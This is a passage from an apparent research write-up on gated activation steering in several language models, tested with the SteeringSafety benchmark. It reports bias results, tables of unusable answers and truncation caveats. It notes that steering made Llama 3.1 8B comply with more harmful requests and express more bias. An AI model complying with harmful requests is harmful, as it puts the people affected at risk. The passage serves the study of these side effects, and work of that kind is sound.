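Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Even with the gate, steering against hallucinations made it comply with more harmful requests, express much more explicit bias and do worse on moral questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a closed gate leaves the answer unchanged, and all of these changes must have come from false triggers. The gate was calibrated on Alpaca prompts. Neither harmful requests nor moral dilemmas look much like those, so the calibration may not have been a good basis for keeping the gate closed on them.

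Gated steering did poorly on bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the gate firing too often, because the bias prompts were so similar to the Alpaca prompts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, gated bias steering sharply lowered accuracy on the self-contradictory passages, which have little to do with bias.

The number of unusable answers also indicates how much the gate helped. The table shows how often a model failed to pick a valid option on the moral questions, out of 18,750 answers across all steering methods and aims.

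| Model | Standard filter | No filter | No filter, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 362 | 421 | 397 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 644 | 745 | 720 |

Dropping the filter added 59 unusable answers on Gemma and 101 on Llama. The gate removed 24 of these on Gemma and 25 on Llama, so on this measure it protected the models less well than the filter did. Few answers were unusable in any set-up, and unusable answers are only one kind of damage.

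Most prompts in SteeringSafety are short. A separate test of reasoning over long documents found few side effects from steering. Siu and colleagues stopped each answer after 64 tokens for datasets that aren't multiple-choice, so their scores would not reflect any damage that appears later in a reply.
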